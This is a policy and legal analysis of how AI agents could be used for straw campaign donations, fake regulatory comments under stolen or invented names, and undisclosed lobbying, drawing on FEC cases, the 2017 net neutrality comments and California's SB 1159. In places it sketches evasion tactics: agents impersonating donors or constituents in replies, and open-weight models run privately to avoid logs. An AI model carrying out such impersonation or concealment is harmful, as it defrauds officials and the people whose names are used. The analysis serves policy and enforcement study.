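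Nobody has proved this allegation. The complainants rely on timing, motive and the daughter's apparent means. She is a self-employed financial consultant in her mid-twenties, and her only earlier recorded contribution was $20 to Pete Buttigieg. Those facts are a good reason to ask where the $3.5 million came from, but a billionaire's daughter may have money of her own. If her father gave her the money without suggesting that she contribute it, she would probably be the true source under the reasoning in *Whittemore*.

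The clue worked because $3.5 million was so large a sum for one name. Split among 1,000 names, it would be $3,500 each, an unremarkable gift from a surgeon or a retired lawyer. An agent could search public records for people with suitable jobs, homes and voting histories and use only their names, so checking whether donors could afford their gifts would reveal almost nothing.

Stolen names do create another risk for the principal, because anyone can read the reports. A surgeon in Ohio might look herself up and find a contribution she never made. A reporter might contact 20 of the listed donors. If the names were invented, an agent could answer the reporter's emails and perhaps phone calls, but it couldn't meet the reporter in person.

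### Gifts that look alike

Victor also left evidence of the scheme in how he paid for five of the eight straw contributions. He used money from his own trust to buy five consecutively numbered bank cheques for $2,500 each, and gave them all to the Cain campaign. When the campaign asked who the five contributors were, Victor had a representative reply that they were his wife and four children. None of them had supplied any money, but the campaign reported the gifts under their names.

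The campaign noticed the cluster and asked a sensible question, but accepted a false answer. The FEC's case began later, with sworn complaints from Tyler Erdman. An automated check of donation forms would presumably have the same weakness if an agent could supply a believable explanation.

Agents are also less likely to produce such an obvious cluster, because they can vary the amounts, spread the gifts over months and choose donors with different employers. But smaller gifts require more donors. If the average gift is half the maximum, the principal in the earlier example needs 200 names instead of 100, and each extra name adds personal details that somebody could check. The false donors could also give to other candidates to look more natural, but that would use up money.

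Investigators could also use software to search the public reports for groups of first-time donors who support the same few candidates and whose details match no voter or property records. The search would also flag many honest people, such as guests at a fundraising dinner, whose gifts tend to be similar and to arrive together. A pattern in the reports is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to look at payment records.

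### People who talk

Human straw donor schemes become harder to keep secret as they grow. Suppose, for illustration, that each donor independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling someone who reports the scheme. The chance that at least one donor does so is about 6 per cent with three donors and about 87 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

TransDigm took over Calspan in May 2023. Sauer mentioned the repayments to the new owner, apparently without realising that they were illegal. Calspan hired lawyers, who interviewed the donors and searched company emails, and it reported itself to the FEC that August. Both executives later joined the self-report. Invitations to two of the fundraisers had included a warning that corporate money was not allowed, which somewhat weakens the executives' excuse that they did not know the rules.

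Fear of prison is another reason. Singh pleaded guilty to six charges and testified against Bankman-Fried. He received a sentence of time served and three years' supervised release, Blockworks reported in *Ex-FTX engineering head avoids prison, sentenced to 3 years supervised release*. Salame, who pleaded guilty but did not testify, got seven and a half years. Their crimes were not identical, but a defendant's lawyer would probably still see the gap between their sentences as a reason to testify.

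This route closes almost completely when software replaces the donors. An agent can't be sent to prison, so it has nothing to gain from a plea bargain. If the scheme uses invented names, the principal may be the only human who knows about it. A rich principal would often involve an assistant or an accountant, but two or three confidants are much less likely to leak than 100 recruits.

Human witnesses can also be unreliable, especially when they work for the suspect. According to a report by FEC lawyers, a complainant alleged after the TransGas settlement that Victor had used bribery and threats to make straw donors give the FEC false or misleading testimony.

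### What agents leave behind

A scheme that uses AI agents would leave records that a human scheme might not. The agent's provider may have logs of the principal's instructions, the websites the agent visited, the forms it filled in and the payments it tried to make. A donation platform can record the internet address and device behind each gift, and how long the form took to complete. Banks, email services and phone companies have records of any accounts the agent opened with them.

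The principal's instructions to the agent would be the most valuable evidence. A log in which the principal tells an agent to find 100 donors and repay them would be direct evidence, which complainants such as those in *Lewicki* rarely have. It would also be harder to explain away than a witness's memory of a conversation several years earlier.

A careful principal could avoid leaving this log by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private computer. Commercial providers may also delete their records after a while. The remaining traces would be spread across many companies, and each might see only a few ordinary transactions.

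The bigger difficulty is that investigators must suspect the principal before they ask for these records. Unless the provider looks for straw donor schemes itself, its logs can only prove schemes that investigators already know about. Informants used to raise that first suspicion, but with agents it would more often have to come from a bank or donation platform that noticed unusual payments.

### Prison sentences and fines

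Even a small straw donor scheme can be a felony. According to Inside Political Law, knowing and wilful violations totalling more than $10,000 carry up to two years in prison, and those totalling more than $25,000 carry up to five. At the $3,500 limit, three straw donors are enough to pass the first threshold and eight to pass the second. The example principal with 100 false donors would far exceed both. Prosecutors often add a charge of causing a false statement to the FEC.

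The best-known prison sentences are hard to interpret because the defendants had usually committed other crimes. Salame's 90-month sentence also covered a conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and he had to forfeit more than $6 million and pay more than $5 million in restitution. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years, but prosecutors had dropped the separate campaign finance charge and used the donations as part of their wider fraud case. His sentence therefore doesn't show how a court would punish a straw donor scheme alone.

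In August 2024, prosecutors in the FTX investigation also charged Michelle Bond, Salame's partner, who had run for Congress in 2022. According to ABC News' *Ex-Congressional candidate and FTX executive's romantic partner indicted on campaign finance charges*, the indictment alleges that Bond received $400,000 through a sham consulting agreement with FTX and used it to finance her campaign. An AI agent could easily draft the contract and invoices for such a deal, and even produce some consulting work.

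Companies sometimes face criminal penalties too. Dannenbaum Engineering, a Houston company, agreed to pay $1.6 million over a scheme to reimburse employees' contributions, and its president pleaded guilty to one campaign finance charge. The company paid under a deferred prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors hold off on a case while the company meets certain conditions (Woodson, 2020, *DOJ Announces Major Penalties in Corporate Reimbursement Scheme*).

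Civil penalties are usually much smaller. Victor and TransGas admitted to knowing and wilful violations and paid $65,000, just over three times the $20,000 they had disguised. They were allowed to pay part of it in four monthly instalments. Calspan, Sauer and Meier jointly paid $25,000, about 1.7 times the sum involved, according to FEC's *MUR #8363*. Tomfoolery was fined $25,000, a third of the $75,000 it had given. In one of the larger settlements listed in FEC's *Civil Penalties 50k*, Cancer Treatment Centers of America and its executives agreed to pay $288,000 for corporate contributions made in other people's names.

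On these figures, a fine alone may not deter a rich principal. A donor who expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and a fine at the TransGas rate, would face an expected fine of about 33 cents for each dollar given. Nobody knows the true chance of discovery, and a principal who trusts an agent to hide the scheme might put it much lower. The threat of prison matters more, but prosecutors have to prove a knowing and wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt.

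The FEC often does not penalize people who lend their names to a straw donor scheme. It did not pursue Victor's straw donors, and it took no action against the five Calspan executives who had only been reimbursed. In an older case, the developer Rhodes and his companies repaid employees in cash for contributions, including $10,000 to the Reid Committee. The FEC reported that Rhodes and his companies shared a $148,000 penalty, while two people who had helped and lent their names paid $5,500 each. Leniency toward minor participants makes sense when they can help prove the case against the person who paid them, but it is of no use when those participants are software.

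### How the FEC handles a complaint

Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC, but it must be written and sworn. The people accused can reply. The agency's lawyers then compare the two accounts and write a report recommending what the commissioners should do.

The commissioners first vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law. This finding takes the case further and needs four votes, however many commissioners take part. After an investigation, they may vote on whether there is "probable cause", a stronger finding, and the agency tries to settle. In simpler cases such as TransGas and Calspan, it settles before that second finding. If talks fail, the commissioners can vote to sue.

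The law allows no more than three of the six commissioners to come from one party, so the four votes needed to open an investigation normally have to include one from the other party. A three-to-three tie blocks the investigation, and the commissioners usually then close the file, as they did in *Lewicki*. The complainant can ask a court to review the dismissal. FEC records show that in the case of the American Conservative Union, a motion to find probable cause, which also needed four votes, failed by two to three. The commissioners still accepted a settlement with the organisation.

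Cases move slowly even when the company confesses and the commissioners agree. Aspen Lodging Group, which ran Provenance Hotels, told the FEC in September 2020 that it had broken the law (FEC, 2022). The violations were excessive contributions that the company had reimbursed. The commissioners did not find reason to believe a violation had occurred until 15 November 2022, when they voted 6–0 (Allen, 2022). They accepted a settlement, including a civil penalty, on 23 May 2023 (Hart, 2023). The process took 32 months, although the commission had no quorum for part of 2020.

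The FEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Calspan and its two executives twice agreed to extend the deadline for Sauer's $500 contribution, which would otherwise have passed in February 2024. A principal who had hidden behind 100 agents would have no reason to agree to an extension.

A complaint can also help produce both a prosecution and a fine. The Campaign Legal Center complained about a straw donor scheme at Navatek, a defence contractor, and three executives eventually pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In February 2025 the FEC fined the renamed company $325,000, more than double the unlawful contribution. The Campaign Legal Center, which regularly files these complaints, calls that outcome rare in *Major Victory*.

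### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC lost the ability to do most of this on 30 April 2025, when Allen Dickerson's departure left it with three commissioners, one short of a quorum. One commissioner had resigned in January, and Trump had dismissed another, Ellen Weintraub, who disputed his power to do so. Another resignation in October left two commissioners, both Democrats. In *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report, Garrett (2025) counts this as the fourth loss of quorum in the agency's history. The longest earlier one lasted about nine months.

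The agency's lawyers recommended the Calspan settlement in a memo dated 28 March 2025, and all four commissioners then in office voted for it. About a month later, the agency could not have accepted it.

Contribution limits and reporting duties stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum. Staff kept publishing campaign reports and flagging excessive contributions and missing information, but the agency could not open an investigation or impose a penalty. The complaint about Herrera's contributions arrived during this period. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting by December 2026, and about a third were close to the five-year deadline. The people accused in those roughly 100 cases may escape a penalty because the commission could not vote.

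The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December. The Senate Rules Committee had advanced both along party lines the week before, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, and Greenwood thought their confirmation likely. The reform group Issue One issued a press release before the vote, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, that treats the result as certain.

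With two new commissioners, the FEC would have four, two from each party. Every enforcement decision would then have to be unanimous, so any one commissioner could stop an investigation. The agency has also lost many experienced staff, and it estimates in its annual report that those who left in the 2026 financial year took about 229 years of institutional knowledge with them.

Delay would be especially harmful in a case involving AI agents. Banks have to keep many of their records for five years, but an AI provider may delete its logs much sooner. If 19 months pass after a complaint before anyone can demand documents, the bank may still have records of the transfers, but the principal's instructions to the agent, which would explain them, may be gone.

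### The ActBlue inquiry

Garrett notes that the Justice Department could still prosecute straw donor schemes while the FEC had no quorum. On 24 April 2025, six days before the quorum lapsed, Trump signed a memorandum telling the attorney general to investigate straw and foreign contributions through online fundraising platforms and report back within 180 days. The memorandum named only one platform, the Democrats' ActBlue.

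The memorandum drew on an inquiry by House Republicans. According to the president, the inquiry found that ActBlue had detected at least 22 "significant fraud campaigns" in recent years, nearly half of them with a foreign connection, and 237 prepaid-card donations from foreign internet addresses during one 30-day period in 2024. ActBlue replied that the memorandum was unlawful and an attempt to suppress the president's political opponents.

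These figures justify an inquiry, but they do not prove that anyone used a straw donor. Americans living abroad can legally contribute, and a prepaid card can belong to an eligible donor. A "fraud campaign" on a payment site may be thieves making small donations to test stolen card numbers.

The figures are more useful for showing what a platform can see. An agent could convincingly fill in all the personal details that appear in the public reports, but ActBlue could also see the type of card used and the apparent origin of the connection. If a hundred false donors gave through the same platform, its fraud team would probably have a better chance of noticing them than the FEC or anyone reading the public reports.

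## What happens when one sponsor files thousands of public comments?

Federal law does not limit how many comments one person may file on a proposed rule, and no regulator oversees comments the way the FEC oversees campaign contributions. Filing thousands of comments helps a principal only if officials treat them in a way that gives them influence, and whether it is legal depends mostly on whose names are on them.

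### Reasons and head counts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make rules, an agency publishes a proposal and gives "interested persons" a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant comments and explain its final rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must respond to significant comments, and courts can set aside a rule if the agency does not. An agency therefore has to answer a comment that finds a serious mistake in its cost estimate, even if only one person noticed the mistake.

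Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, and they warn that a huge total can hide the few comments with useful information, though they accept that it gives a rough idea of support or opposition. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of what the public wants. This is reasonable, since the Act mentions "views" as well as data, and some rules depend more on values than facts. But people choose whether to comment, so the total was never a fair poll, and it is useless as one if a single person can submit most of the comments.

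Until September 2026, one person could add thousands to the comment total on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, without any AI agents. The site asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and added it to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports a test on a Bureau of Land Management proposal in which the total jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, has since removed the question but has not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that somebody inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

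The public total matters because journalists report it. According to Marcum and Haddad, reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the true number was about 164,000. A sponsor may care more about such coverage than about the agency's written reply.

Agencies already have ways to handle repeated comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. AI agents could evade this by wording every letter differently, as Weiss's program did in 2019, but the agency could use a language model to group the letters by argument. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) describes advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, on using software to find duplicates and tests to keep out bots. The Yale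 Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) reported that the Conference sought consultants in April for a new project on processing comments.

A large number of comments impresses local boards more easily than federal agencies. Board members are often elected, so they have good reason to care how many constituents oppose a rule, and most of their business attracts few comments. A few thousand emails that would get little notice in a big federal proceeding can convince a county commission that opposition is widespread.

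### Is software an "interested person"?

The Administrative Procedure Act defines a person to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations, but not federal agencies. An AI agent fits this list no better than it fits the one in campaign finance law, so it probably has no right of its own to comment. This makes little practical difference, because a comment that an agent sends for its principal is the principal's, and the agency must consider it. The principal still counts as one interested person, even if it uses 100 agents.

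If no principal were behind a comment, the agency would owe its sender nothing, but ignoring the contents might still be unwise. If the comment identified a real error, a court could later ask why the agency relied on a mistake it had been told about, regardless of who or what had reported it.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1159. The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from "person", "interested person" and similar terms in the state's laws on rulemaking, public meetings, public records, environmental review and the coast. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for such laws.

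California's rulemaking law lets an interested person comment through a "duly authorized representative", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The new law probably rules out the argument that an AI agent could be one, but people may still use AI to help with their own comments, provided the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

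Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought it would put obstacles in the public's way without doing much about fraud. They were right about the definition, because somebody who files fake comments claims that a human wrote them, not that a robot is an interested person. The committee proposed adding a ban on such false claims, and the final law prohibits knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" submitted information to a government agency.

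### The net neutrality docket

The largest known case of fake comments predates today's AI agents. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing content or charging companies for faster delivery. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

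*New York Attorney General*, a report for the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021), breaks down the fake comments by source. A campaign by Broadband for America, a broadband industry group, produced more than 8.5 million for repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. Another 1.6 million against repeal came from a source investigators could not identify, and many of them gave addresses outside the United States. The total is about 17.8 million.

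Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 49 cents for each fake comment. The money paid for lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Insurance Journal (2023) explains that they were meant to recruit real supporters with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all made up the responses instead. They took names and addresses they already had and said those people had agreed to join. One company copied details stolen in a data breach. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

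The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* describes a single college student as the apparent source of all 7.7 million comments. James's office found that the student had used automated software and fictitious identities. Without lead generators, the student submitted nearly as many comments as an industry that spent millions of dollars.

The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments are unlikely to have decided the matter. Fake comments against repeal slightly outnumbered those for it, at about 9.3 million to 8.5 million, so counting them would have given the commission no reason to side with the industry. According to internal documents that Arbel cites, the industry had the more modest aim of giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who has already made up his mind can get that cover by pointing to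 a large number of comments, even if they aren't the majority.

### Who paid the penalties

Six companies settled with New York over the fake comments. Three of them settled in 2021 for a total of more than $4.4 million. Of those three, Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million fake comments, React2Media for about 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence for more than 250,000. They also had to change how they run advocacy campaigns.

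The other three settled in 2023 for $615,000, some of which went to Colorado and the San Diego district attorney. LCX and Lead ID had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people. LCX and its principals paid $500,000, while Lead ID and its principal paid $30,000, or two cents per fabricated response. Ifficient, an intermediary, paid $85,000 after passing on more than 840,000 fake responses from lead generators it had hired.

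The six companies together paid about $5 million, not much more than the net neutrality campaign had cost. Lead generators in the campaign had also produced more than a million fake comments on other federal rules and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. LCX alone had fabricated the responses used for about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management.

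The broadband companies paid no penalty, and none of the settlements was with the student. James's office found no evidence that the companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge of fraud", and therefore did not find that they had violated New York law. It did say that the conduct of both raised "serious concerns", Law&Crime reported. Arbel adds that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's part in the campaign.

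A sponsor is therefore fairly safe legally, at least in New York, as long as someone else fabricates the comments and the sponsor doesn't know about it. Broadband for America hired firms that in some cases hired other firms, and each could say it had relied on the firm it hired. A principal who ran 100 agents directly couldn't use that excuse if the agents' records contained an instruction to use other people's names.

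### The South Coast air rules

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric models. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Its board rejected them seven to five after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them.

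Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in a sponsored article that it had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If all 20,000 emails were genuine, about one person in 25 responded, which is not an absurd rate for people CiviClick already counted as advocates.

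Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. The connection is a reason to ask whether the gas company sponsored the campaign, but it does not prove that it did.

The agency's staff had several reasons for suspicion. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a platform that sends emails for its users might well send them all from one address.

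Staff then wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Two said they had sent the messages, and three knew nothing about them.

The agency rightly said that five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch. If the other 167 people had all written their emails, only three of the 172 were false, or about 350 of the 20,000 at the same rate. If none of the 167 had, nearly all of the emails were false. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 15 and 95 per cent. They probably weren't random, since someone who finds a forged email in their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent a real one and forgot about it.

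Clevinger has denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Whether CiviClick used AI matters less than whether the people named had agreed to the emails, since the net neutrality companies put millions of people's names on comments without their consent and without using AI.

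It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments, and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to praise the service. The board was under other pressure too. Klink said that nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, some for the rules and some against. At least two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass.

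Advocates asked the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Later, 22 state and local officials sent Bonta and four district attorneys a similar request that also covered a second campaign in the Bay Area. No formal investigation had begun by March 2026, according to Takemura, and none appears to have been announced since. The agency has considered requiring everyone who comments to prove that they are human, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, but that would not show who had paid for the messages.

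### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The Bay Area campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises its AI, to email the regional air board about pollution rules. The Bay Area Council organised the group that ran the campaign, the Common Sense Coalition, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not consented to emails in their names. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," said one of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo.

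In North Carolina, CiviClick helped to produce emails in favour of a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied, they found that the constituents had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about, Takemura writes. Elsewhere, officials in several communities have received seemingly fake messages against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

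Replying worked in North Carolina because the reply reached the real person. If an agent had opened an email account in the constituent's name, it could have answered the commissioner itself and confirmed the constituent's supposed support for the pipeline. To rule this out, an official would have to find the constituent's phone number or address independently. That is practical for ten emails but not for 20,000, so an agency would have to check a sample and hope that more than 3 per cent of people replied.

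### Whose names are on the comments?

The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarises a study of federal rulemaking by Steven Balla and colleagues. The study distinguishes mass comments, comments attributed to people who did not submit them, and comments generated by software. These categories overlap, since a mass campaign can use software to write comments under stolen names. For legal purposes, it is more useful to ask whose names a sponsor used and whether those people agreed. Suppose a principal wants an agency to receive 10,000 comments against a rule and has 100 agents to produce them.

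The principal runs the greatest legal risk if the agents sign comments with 10,000 names from a leaked database. New York penalised this practice. It will also break California's new law if AI helped to make the false claim, but not if someone merely copied names from a spreadsheet. That gap is odd, because most of the fake net neutrality comments could have fallen into it. The law also states no penalty, so its effect will depend on which other laws prosecutors can use with it.

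Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Filing a comment with the FCC under a stolen name might qualify. The sponsor could argue that the name was not material because the agency has to weigh arguments, not count people. That defence would be stronger for a bare "I oppose this" than for a comment in which a supposed nurse describes patients who lost their insurance, since officials may treat her story as evidence. State and local authorities imposed all the penalties in the net neutrality case, so the settlements do not show how a federal court would rule.

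**Invented names.** If the agents make up 10,000 people, there is no victim to complain. The student's comments appear to be the largest example, and the New York settlements did not cover them. The federal ban on false statements could still apply, though it is again unclear whether the names mattered.

California's new law covers invented people more clearly than Section 30122 does, because it applies to false claims that a natural person took part, whether that person is real or imaginary.

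A careful principal could avoid false names by having 100 agents file 10,000 anonymous comments, which Regulations.gov accepts. If the comments also contained no invented personal details, it would be hard to find a false statement in any one of them. Together they would still deceive by appearing to come from different people, but the Administrative Procedure Act has no rule against that. A California prosecutor might argue that each comment implied a separate human author, but the principal is a natural person and did, in a sense, submit them all.

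If 10,000 people ask for help and each approves a letter that an agent drafted, the comments are lawful. Signers don't have to write their own comments, and advocacy groups have long supplied form letters for supporters to sign. California's law protects this use of AI at ordinary volumes. Free Press, a group that campaigned for net neutrality, argued in 2021 that agencies must not treat genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones. It would also be unfair to discount someone's opinion because a machine improved the grammar.

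It is hard to decide what counts as consent. Clicking "send" under a finished letter is clear consent, but joining a prize draw and overlooking a box about telecommunications policy is not. Nor does signing one petition mean agreeing to every later message on the subject. Personal AI agents will add another version of this problem. A user might tell an agent to "support clean air", and the agent might accept an advocacy group's invitation to comment on a furnace rule that the user has never heard of. It would be hard to call the comment an impersonation, because the agent acted for its user, but an official who phoned the user would get the same baffled answer that the commissioners in North Carolina got.

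The South Coast agency told Planning Magazine that campaigns which "facilitate or automate submissions on behalf of individuals" can be hard to verify. A platform could make verification easier by recording what each person saw and approved. If CiviClick has such records for the 20,000 emails, they could settle much of the dispute.

**Real signers with a hidden sponsor.** 10,000 people agree with the message and know that they are sending it, but nobody tells the agency that the principal paid for the campaign. Broadband for America apparently thought it was paying for this kind of campaign. New York criticised the group for hiding the industry's involvement, but found no violation of state law by the companies behind it. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to reveal who encouraged them, although lobbying laws may sometimes require the sponsor to report its spending.

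The law on public comments is much looser than the law on straw donors. If a principal gives someone a $10 gift card for signing a comment, the signer is still the commenter. The law doesn't treat the principal as the comment's true source, probably because an agency can assess an argument without knowing who paid for it. But that reasoning fails when a board takes 10,000 signatures as a measure of public feeling without knowing that the signers received gift cards.

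### Does volume alone break a rule?

Federal law seems to allow a principal to file many comments through agents as long as they don't impersonate anyone. For example, a principal could have agents file 10,000 comments under its own name. These would do little to suggest broad support, and the agency could reasonably treat them all as one submission.

California comes closest to limiting volume. Its new law protects people who use AI for their own comments only if they do not comment far more than a person ordinarily would. Those who exceed that limit lose the protection, but the law does not separately forbid filing large numbers of comments in one's own name. It also does not set a number. A tenant who used an agent to comment on every housing proposal in Los Angeles might file 300 sincere comments a year and could not tell from the text whether that was too many. If it was, an agency would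 most likely feel free to ignore the comments, which Planning Magazine describes as the purpose of the bill.

California's older law on bots forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It does not cover comments meant to influence an air board's vote, because that vote is not an election.

A principal could also use agents to search a proposed rule and its supporting studies for weaknesses and file 2,000 different objections under its own name. Software that groups similar comments would not help much, because the objections would differ in substance. At half an hour each, they would take one official 1,000 hours, about half a year's work. The agency could use AI to sort the objections and draft replies, but officials would still have to check its work, because a court could set aside the rule if they missed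 a significant objection. An industry that profits from delay might gain more from this than from 10,000 fake supporters, and it would not have to hide its name.

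## Must a sponsor disclose that many advocates work for it?

Besides giving money to candidates and commenting on rules, a principal can try to influence politics by having AI agents write to legislators or post on social media, or by paying people with large followings to post. No single federal law requires a sponsor to reveal that all these advocates work for it. Separate laws cover paid lobbyists, foreign sponsors and online advertisements, and each is hard to apply to AI agents.

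### Who counts as a lobbyist?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register with Congress and name their clients. The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication, including email, to a covered official on a client's behalf about matters such as federal legislation, rules, contracts or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and senior appointees, but not most career civil servants.

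The definition of a lobbying contact has 19 exceptions. Written comments in a public proceeding are exempt, so a comment campaign does not by itself require anyone to register. Neither do articles, speeches or broadcasts addressed to the public.

Under the U.S. Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. Lobbying, including research and planning for the contacts, must also take up at least 20 per cent of the time the individual spends working for that client over three months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a bill but becomes a lobbyist only when she contacts her congressman a second time.

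A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. All others have 45 days to register.

Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates that 97 per cent of those who filed new lobbying registrations in a recent year also filed the quarterly reports that were due. This figure covers only those who registered, so it doesn't show how many should have registered and didn't.

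### A hundred agents and no lobbyist

A gas company that wanted to change a bill could hire a full-time lobbyist for $40,000 a quarter to contact members of Congress, but it would have to register and report regularly on her work. It could instead ask an existing employee to spend six hours of her 40-hour week instructing 100 AI agents. The agents would study each member's record, write individual emails in the company's name and answer the replies. If each agent wrote once to every member, they would send the 53,500 messages in the earlier example.

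The company probably doesn't have to register. An agent is not an "individual", so it cannot be a lobbyist. The messages are probably the employee's own contacts, as they would be if a secretary had typed them, but lobbying takes up only 15 per cent of her time, too little to make her a lobbyist. The software's hours don't count, because the test is based on the services the individual provides. The company may spend $60,000 a quarter on the agents, but the $16,000 threshold only exempts small spenders. Exceeding it does not require an organisation that employs no lobbyist to register.

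The result would be different if an outside consultant did the same job. If she spent six hours a week on the agents and did nothing else for the company, all her time for that client would be lobbying. Her firm would have to register if the company paid it more than $3,500 a quarter. But with agents, the firm might be able to charge less. At $3,500, the 53,500 messages would cost about 6.5 cents each.

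In this example, members of Congress know which company is writing to them, but they wouldn't if the agents posed as constituents. The federal ban on false statements may cover fake comments to agencies, but it applies to Congress mainly in administrative matters and official investigations. It probably doesn't cover an invented constituent's letter about a bill.

A January 2026 bill, the U.S. Congress' *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), would lower the time threshold from 20 to 10 per cent. That would make the gas company's employee a lobbyist, unless she left more of the work to the agents and cut her own time on it to three hours a week. The bill would also treat some paid advisers as having made the contacts they direct, but only when "another individual" makes the contact, so that provision would not cover someone who directs software.

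A principal can also hide behind human lobbyists by funding the groups that hire them. If a coalition hires a lobbyist, the registration lists the coalition as the client, not its members. The registration must also name any other organisation that puts more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and actively helps to plan or supervise it. A company could therefore give 100 groups $5,000 each, or $500,000 a quarter, and direct their lobbying without appearing on any form. A rich individual could give each group more and still not be named, because the Act's definition of "organization" leaves out individuals.

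### Appeals to the public

The Act also does not cover grassroots lobbying, which means urging members of the public to contact officials. An organisation that does only this need not register, however much it spends (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In 2007 the Senate considered a bill that would have covered firms if clients paid them enough for this work, but voted 55 to 43 to remove the provision. Even that provision would have exempted organisations that used their own staff to campaign for themselves, so it would probably not have covered a company using its own AI agents.

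Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) put federal lobbying revenue at more than $5 billion in the first year of Trump's second term. That sum largely leaves out influencers and paid grassroots campaigns, and Congress has shown little interest in revising the disclosure law.

Some states regulate grassroots lobbying, including Washington, which has done so since the 1970s. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Grass roots lobbying campaigns*, anyone whose spending on urging the public to influence legislation exceeds a set threshold must register as the campaign's sponsor. The Washington Administrative Code's *Changes in dollar amounts* sets the threshold at $1,500 in a month or $3,000 in three months. The sponsor must name its funders, the people who manage the campaign and any firms it hired, and state what it pays them. Its advertisements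 must carry its real name, and those that cost $1,000 or more must list the five largest contributors.

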